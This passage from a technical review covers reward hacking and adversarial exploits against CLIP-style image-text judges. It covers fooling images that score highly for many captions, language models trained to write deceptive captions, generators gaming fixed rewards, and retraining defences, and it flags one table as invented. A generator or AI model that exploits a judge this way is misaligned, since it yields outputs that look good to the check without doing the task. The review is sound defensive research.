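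Neither kind of hard negative would teach a judge to reject artefacts. A woman with three arms in a red coat still fits "a woman in a red coat" better than "a woman in a blue coat", so the judge can choose the right caption without penalising the extra arm. Generated images could make the problem worse. TripletCLIP and TROHN-Img treat each generated image as a correct match for its own caption, so training on a deformed image raises the judge's score for similar deformed images. Removing defective images by hand, as in the training of DeFlowCritic, avoids this but still gives the judge no examples of artefacts to reject.

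### One image that fits many texts

Before most of these experiments, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) had searched for images directly, without limiting the search to images a text-to-image model would normally produce. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* reports single images that CLIP scores highly for many unrelated texts. One such image scored about 0.54 for each of the titles of ten famous paintings, though a person would see none of the paintings in it. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles.

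CLIP scored an image optimised for 25 ImageNet classes above 99.9% of the real photographs in those classes. A second image, which still looked much like an ordinary photograph, outscored 99.8% of them, and a third, found without access to CLIP's weights, outscored 97.9%. On the 975 classes that the search had not targeted, the three images outscored between 74% and 89% of the real photographs. BLIP and SigLIP have the same weakness.

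Freiberger and colleagues connect the weakness to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors. Even a well-matched photograph and caption usually score only about 0.3, so an unnatural image can score higher with many captions at once.

These images' scores come almost entirely from the image-only term, *a*. Averaged over the ten titles, *a* is about 0.54 for the fooling image and 0.15 for the Mona Lisa, and the fooling image's scores differ by only about 0.01 between titles. A loss that compares captions for one image therefore has almost nothing to correct. NegCLIP's column-wise loss would push the image's score down very strongly, but only if the image were in the batch. Training a judge such as CLIC, which keeps CLIP's image encoder frozen, would not change the image's vector. Freiberger and colleagues did not test a judge trained on hard negatives.

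It is also uncertain whether a search through a text-to-image generator would reach such images. The one found without CLIP's weights came from Stable Diffusion's image decoder, so the last stage of that generator can produce them. But the search bypassed the denoising process that normally produces the decoder's input.

### Searching for deceptive captions

One can also keep the image fixed and search for a false caption that the judge prefers to the true one. MAC (Multimodal Adversarial Compositionality), a benchmark by Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, measures how often a language model succeeds at this. A new caption *c̃* for an image *x* with true caption *c* must meet four criteria:

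- The judge scores it higher than the true caption: *s*(*x*, *c̃*) > *s*(*x*, *c*).
- Three language models agree that it does not follow from the true caption.
- It differs from the true caption by fewer word changes than half the average caption length, or about five words on COCO.
- It obeys the instructions, which forbid easy tricks such as inserting "not".

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which all four conditions hold. It probably overstates the judges' errors somewhat, because a caption that adds a true detail, such as the colour of a rug, does not follow from the original caption but may still fit the image. When Ahn and colleagues had people check 50 captions, the checkers largely agreed with the language models, but those captions described videos.

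With one attempt per image, captions written with SugarCrepe's method succeeded against CLIP 2.4% of the time, and those written with TripletCLIP's method succeeded 6.3% of the time. The language model Llama-3.1-8B reached 6.9% with one attempt and 19.2% with four to choose from. Ahn and colleagues then trained Llama on its own successful captions, favouring a varied set, which raised the rate to 42.1%. A judge that rarely fails on a fixed set of altered captions can therefore still fail often when captions are optimised against it.

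The targets included NegCLIP. The table gives success rates in percent on COCO, with four attempts per caption.

| Judge | Llama before training | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.2 | 42.1 |
| SigLIP | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| NegCLIP | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| BLIP | 14.7 | 32.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.3 | 36.4 |

NegCLIP was about as easy to deceive as CLIP, even though NegCLIP was trained on COCO captions. However, the CLIP model in this comparison is ViT-H/14, which is much larger than the ViT-B/32 model NegCLIP started from. NegCLIP may therefore be harder to deceive than its own starting model, so the table doesn't show whether the hard negatives helped. It does show that a search over captions still found many errors in NegCLIP.

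NegCLIP misjudged 25.4% of the captions that Ahn and colleagues selected for their effect on CLIP, compared with 40.8% of those selected for their effect on NegCLIP. The two judges therefore share some errors but not all. Retraining may have moved errors elsewhere, but the judges also differ in size and original training, which could produce the same pattern.

A search over captions is also weak evidence about a search over images. It can succeed by finding words that raise the score for almost any picture, which means raising the caption-only term *h*(*c*). Without the preference for variety, the deceptive captions relied heavily on a few words, such as "vintage", which suggests that this happens. In best-of-*n*, all the images are scored against the same prompt, so *h* cancels and these errors would not affect which image wins.

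### Which negatives address which exploits

None of these searches tested the same judge trained with and without hard negatives, so the entries below, except the results for CrossPairs, VisMin and NegCLIP, are inferred from what each kind of training compares.

| Exploit | Altered captions | Generated images of altered captions |
|---|---|---|
| A requested object or colour is missing | Help, if the judge reads the prompt | Help directly |
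| Objects are in the wrong places, or colours on the wrong objects | Help some judges; CrossPairs improved one of two spatial tests | Should help if the images are correct, but VisMin's did not improve spatial relations in CLIP |
| Colours are oversaturated, or every image drifts to one style | No direct effect | Help only if the favoured style is usually wrong in training |
| Bodies or objects are deformed | No direct effect | No help, and possible harm if deformed images count as correct |
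| The image is black, blank or of another subject | May increase the penalty for a mismatch, but do not limit *a* | Help only near the training images |
| One image scores highly for many texts | Almost no effect | Almost no effect unless such images enter training |
| The selected images are all alike | No effect | No effect |
| A false caption outscores the true one | Help with the kinds of change used in training, but NegCLIP still failed in 41% of cases | May help indirectly, by improving *m* |

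## Retraining on the images the search finds

Hard negatives written in advance leave many exploits unfixed. An obvious remedy is to search for images that the judge overrates and retrain it with those as negatives. Testing whether this works requires another search after retraining, which few studies have done.

### One round of the loop

A complete round has five steps:

1. Search for images that the current judge scores highly.
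2. Have an independent check, preferably human raters, label the top-scoring images as good or as exploits.
3. Add the exploits to the training data as wrong images for their prompts.
4. Retrain the judge.
5. Search again from scratch, with new prompts and new starting noise.

Suppose that raters look at the top-scoring images for "a red cup on a blue table" and find a good image *x*<sup>+</sup> and an exploit *x*<sup>−</sup>. A suitable loss compares the two directly:

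$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exploit}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(x^+,c)/\tau}}{e^{s(x^+,c)/\tau}+e^{s(x^-,c)/\tau}}$$

The caption-only term *h* cancels here, but the image-only term *a* and the matching term *m* both remain, as they do in a search.

The loop's negatives come from the current judge's errors, so they change as the judge changes, whereas NegCLIP's script would produce the same altered captions for any judge. Nobody has to anticipate the errors, but the loop only covers those its search finds, and someone has to label the images in every round.

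The good images should come from the same search as the exploits. If every image from the search counts as wrong, the judge can lower its loss by recognising traces of the search, much as some judges learned to recognise altered captions. An exploit may also be a correct image for another prompt. A picture of a blue cup on a red table, for example, should also appear in the training data with its own caption, so that the judge does not simply lower its *a*.

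The check in step 2 has to differ from the judge. In *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used one classifier's gradients to steer a generator towards an ImageNet class, then picked the best of eight images with either the same classifier or a second one. A third classifier, not used in the search, recognised the intended class in 35.8% of cases when the same classifier was used for steering and picking, and in 49.2% when the second was used for picking. The second classifier apparently rejected some images that had fooled the first. The researchers suggest using a search to find a judge's weaknesses and then training a more robust judge on them, but they did not try it.

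### New fooling images after the retraining

The clearest test of the whole loop uses fooling images, which CLIP scores highly for many unrelated texts. Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and added a random-noise image and a fooling image to each batch of 20. They labelled both with a special token for unnatural images. After every training step, they ran one step of the search to adapt the fooling image to the updated CLIP.

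After retraining, the judge scored noise and the original fooling image well below real photographs. But when Freiberger and colleagues searched again from scratch, they found a new fooling image that scored about as high as the average real photograph for every label they targeted.

This was a fairly weak version of the loop because it followed a single fooling image, made one pass through the data and used a very low learning rate. A larger and more varied set of exploits might have worked better.

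Instead of retraining CLIP, their second defence moves the image vectors and text vectors towards each other until the modality gap, the distance between their averages, has halved. The table gives the percentage of real photographs in the targeted classes that each fooling image outscored.

| How the search made the image | Original image, before the shift | Original image, after | New image, after |
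|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from noise | 99.9 | 3.2 | 63.2 |
| Search without CLIP's weights | 97.9 | 1.3 | 38.6 |
| Gradient changes to a photograph | 99.8 | 1.9 | 44.6 |

The defence helped against the new images, but much less than against the original ones, and each new image still outscored between 39% and 63% of the photographs. Testing on the original images alone would make the problem look almost solved.

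Freiberger and colleagues also trained a separate detector to filter out fooling images before they reach CLIP. It correctly classified 99.0% of 10,000 test images, half of them fooling images. The fooling images came from the same search method as those used to train the detector, and the paper reports no search for images that fool CLIP and the detector together. Given what happened with the other two defences, the 99.0% is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against such a search.

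### Negatives from the judge's own gradients

Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, made the search part of every training step. Their judge, CLIP-JEM, starts from CLIP. For each caption, the procedure takes an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the judge's score. The result, *x̃*<sub>*i*</sub>, then serves as a wrong image for caption *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the real photograph *x*<sub>*i*</sub> as the right one. In the notation used for NegCLIP, the loss for choosing images is roughly

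$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j,c_i)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(\tilde{x}_j,c_i)/\tau}}$$

A second loss trains the judge to keep scoring real photographs highly after tiny changes chosen to lower their scores. Training updates only the image encoder.

Retraining treats every image the search finds as a negative, with no independent check of whether it fits its caption. This hardly matters at first, because CLIP's gradients turn noise into unrecognisable patterns. But as the judge improves, the search begins to produce recognisable pictures, and the loss penalises them even if they fit their captions.

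Ganz and Elad searched their finished judge, CLIP-JEM, because they use it to generate images without a separate generator. The search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels 50 times to raise the judge's score. They measured the results with FID, which is lower when the statistics of a set of images are closer to those of real photographs. CLIP-JEM reached 26.7, compared with 82.0 for a judge of the same size trained only with the second loss. Training on negatives from the judge's own gradients therefore removed many unnatural high-scoring images, at least for a search like the one used in training.

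They also tested a different attack on a smaller version of the judge. This attack makes barely visible changes that lower the scores of good images and raise the scores of bad ones. Here, a good image is a photograph that an editing model has changed according to a text instruction.

| Image | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited as requested | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
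| Unedited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

The attack causes CLIP to score noise higher than a correctly edited photograph, but it doesn't change CLIP-JEM's ranking. Larger changes to the image might still do so, and a search through a generator isn't limited to small ones.

CLIP-JEM's images still had compositional errors. On T2I-CompBench, images from the largest CLIP-JEM model scored 0.57 for colours, above Stable Diffusion 2's 0.51, but only 0.08 for spatial relations, below Stable Diffusion 2's 0.13. The frozen text encoder may be partly responsible, because training on new images cannot separate two captions that have nearly the same vector. Training a judge might therefore require altered captions for the text encoder and images from a search for the image encoder.

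*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also makes the judge more robust without collecting exploits. It perturbs the judge's input images and weights, and trains the generator with gradients from the resulting smoother judge. This raised the HPSv2.1 score and the other measures, whereas training with the original judge raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered the others.

### Training the judge alongside the generator

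In reinforcement learning, the generator itself produces a steady supply of high-scoring images. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, used these to retrain the judge during the run. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO to raise the judge's score, while the judge learns to tell the generator's images from a set of high-quality reference images. If *s*<sub>φ</sub> is the judge's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the two objectives are in essence

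$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[s_\phi(x,c)\big],\qquad \min_\phi\;-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ref}}\big[\log s_\phi(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log(1-s_\phi(x))\big]$$

With PickScore as the judge, Mao and colleagues apply the second objective only when the generator's images score higher on average than the references, which they treat as a sign of possible reward hacking. Limiting the updates may also keep training stable. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) found that a judge that keeps changing destabilises optimisation, and it also updates its judge only when the generator's reward passes a threshold.

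Mao and colleagues compared Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO, which uses the same kind of reinforcement learning but a fixed judge. Both methods raised PickScore by about the same amount, from 21.70 to 22.82 with the fixed judge and 22.78 with the retrained one. But experts who compared the images for 100 prompts preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality 70% of the time. With a KL penalty added, Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of only 21.84. Retraining the judge thus allowed a high score with less damage to the images, although Mao and colleagues note that training with PickScore still tends to lower image quality relative to the original generator.

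Another version replaces PickScore with the image encoder DINO and trains only a small added layer to separate reference images from generated ones. Experts preferred the resulting images to the original generator's on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and to those from Flow-GRPO with PickScore on quality in 93.5%.

The reference images came from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, so the judge learns to reward images that resemble Qwen-Image's output. Mao and colleagues show this by switching to anime references, after which the generator draws in an anime style. Like Aesthetic Score, the DINO judge is not given the prompt, so it cannot penalise an attractive picture of a blue cup on a red table when the prompt asked for a red cup on a blue table.

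Adv-GRPO also labels images by their source, without an independent check. It trains the judge to treat every generated image as wrong, even one that satisfies the prompt, and every reference image as right. These labels can correct a drift in style, but they don't directly indicate which generated images contain a compositional error.

The results also don't show that the final judge is hard to exploit. The generator's images outscored the references throughout training, which is a warning sign by the paper's own criterion. Mao and colleagues don't report a proper test, which would freeze the final judge and search against it with a new generator or another method.

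Other papers use similar judges to train faster generators. *RAPID^3* (2025) keeps a fixed judge and adds a second one, trained during the run, that scores how closely images made with a shortcut resemble those of the full generator. *AdvDMD* (2026) follows Adv-GRPO and uses this kind of judge as the reward.

### Adding a check for each known exploit

Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and add a second score that penalises known exploits. ArtifactReward, by Hong and colleagues, does this for deformed bodies and objects. It prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

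An automatic procedure used about 200 labelled images to improve the question put to the model, without retraining the model. It collected images that the model misjudged when given the current question, had a language model work out why and rewrite the question, and kept the best versions. The final question mentions specific faults, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic effects.

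On the 202 pairs of clean and damaged images, ArtifactReward had an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the best existing judge. It still scored the damaged image higher in 39 pairs. If some of these pairs were also used to develop the question, its accuracy on new images may be lower.

Hong and colleagues then added the score to the rewards they had already tested. The table shows GPT-4o's grades for images from the larger Janus-Pro generator.

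| Main reward | Realism, alone | With ArtifactReward | Aesthetics, alone | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| Multimodal judge | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Realism rose in every case, most with HPS. Aesthetics fell with both rewards that include HPS, probably because the images became less saturated. Grades for matching the intended meaning changed little, which makes sense because ArtifactReward does not receive the prompt.

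This training was in effect a search against ArtifactReward, and GPT-4o's grades show no sign that the generator exploited it badly. But Hong and colleagues don't report searching for damaged images that ArtifactReward accepts, or retraining it on the 39 pairs it got wrong. A search that optimised ArtifactReward harder, or used it as the only reward, might find many more errors.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a complete loop with FLUX.2-dev, a large current generator. They first trained it with a judge of human preferences and two checklists, one for what the prompt requests and one for unwanted additions. They then audited 205 of its failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified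 another style.

For each exploit, they added a question for a vision-language model and trained the generator again. One question was whether the image was free of garbled text. The other, used only for prompts where photorealism would be a mistake, was whether the image was more photorealistic than one from the original generator.

The answers work as a one-sided veto. If *z* is the standardised preference score and *v* is 1 when either question detects an exploit, the new score is

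$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

An exploit with a preference score of 1.5 therefore drops to 0, while one at −0.4 stays at −0.4. An image earns nothing extra for passing the questions, so the generator cannot raise its reward just by satisfying them. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator to the original 63.5% of the time with the veto, and 52.6% of the time when the answers were instead added to the reward as another score. With PickScore as the preference judge, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%.

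The veto did not improve on the first round of training, however, which had a win rate of 64.2%. The generator also failed on different prompts. It clearly lost to the original on 204 of 1,000 prompts after the first round and on 234 after the second, with only 92 in common, so 112 losses disappeared and 142 new ones appeared. Some of this change is probably chance, since Ban and colleagues ran each version once, and a loss is not always an exploit. Still, it is what one would expect if blocking two exploits had replaced some errors with others. Ban and colleagues do not report a second audit, which could have identified the new failures.

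### An acceptance test

None of these studies fully reports which exploits disappeared after retraining, which became rarer and which were new. A test for this needs the old judge, the retrained judge and a third judge retrained for equally long on ordinary images. Without the third judge, researchers cannot separate the benefit of training on the exploits from the benefit of more training.

Each judge should select from the same stored images at several values of *n*, for prompts not used to find the exploits. A second search method, such as noise optimisation, should then run for the same number of steps against each judge. If the loop found its exploits with best-of-*n*, the second method tests whether the judge has only learned to reject the kind of image that best-of-*n* finds.

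People should label the selected images without knowing which judge selected each one. For each failure, they should record the main fault, or "other" if it fits no known type, and later sort the "other" cases into new types. They should also label a random image for each prompt, because a judge whose picks are no better than random has little value, even if it selects few exploits of the known types.

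The figures in the next table are invented. They give the percentage of 400 new prompts for which the selected image was an exploit, grouped by the image's main fault. The three numbers in the best-of-*n* columns are for *n* = 16, 128 and 1,024. The table omits the control judge for brevity.

| Main fault | Best-of-*n*, old judge | Best-of-*n*, retrained | Noise search, old judge | Noise search, retrained | Result |
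|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the wrong objects | 8 / 14 / 19 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 22 | 0 | Removed |
| Requested object missing | 6 / 10 / 15 | 1 / 4 / 9 | 17 | 13 | Made rarer |
| Extra copies of an object | 0 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 / 13 | 2 | 18 | Moved here |
| Deformed bodies | 3 / 4 / 6 | 3 / 4 / 6 | 8 | 8 | Unchanged |
| All exploits | 17 / 29 / 41 | 6 / 14 / 28 | 49 | 39 | |

Retraining cuts exploits by about two thirds at *n* = 16, a third at *n* = 1,024, and a fifth under the noise search. The retrained judge selects about as many exploits from 1,024 images as the old one did from 128, so a search must be roughly eight times as large to yield the same number.

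"Removed" applies only to the searches in the table. There were no cases in 400 prompts, which means the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence, and a stronger search might raise that rate. Missing objects are clearly rarer than before retraining, but their rate rises with *n* and is almost back to its old level under the noise search.

The retrained judge may have begun to overrate images with extra copies, or it may score them as before and select them only because the images that used to win now score lower. Comparing the old and new judges' scores on the stored images can show which happened. If images with extra copies now score higher relative to the good images for the same prompts, the retraining created the error. If not, the old judge made the same error, but it went unseen because the colour exploits scored higher still.

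In either case, these images can serve as negatives in the next round. The 400 prompts then become training material, so the next test needs new prompts.
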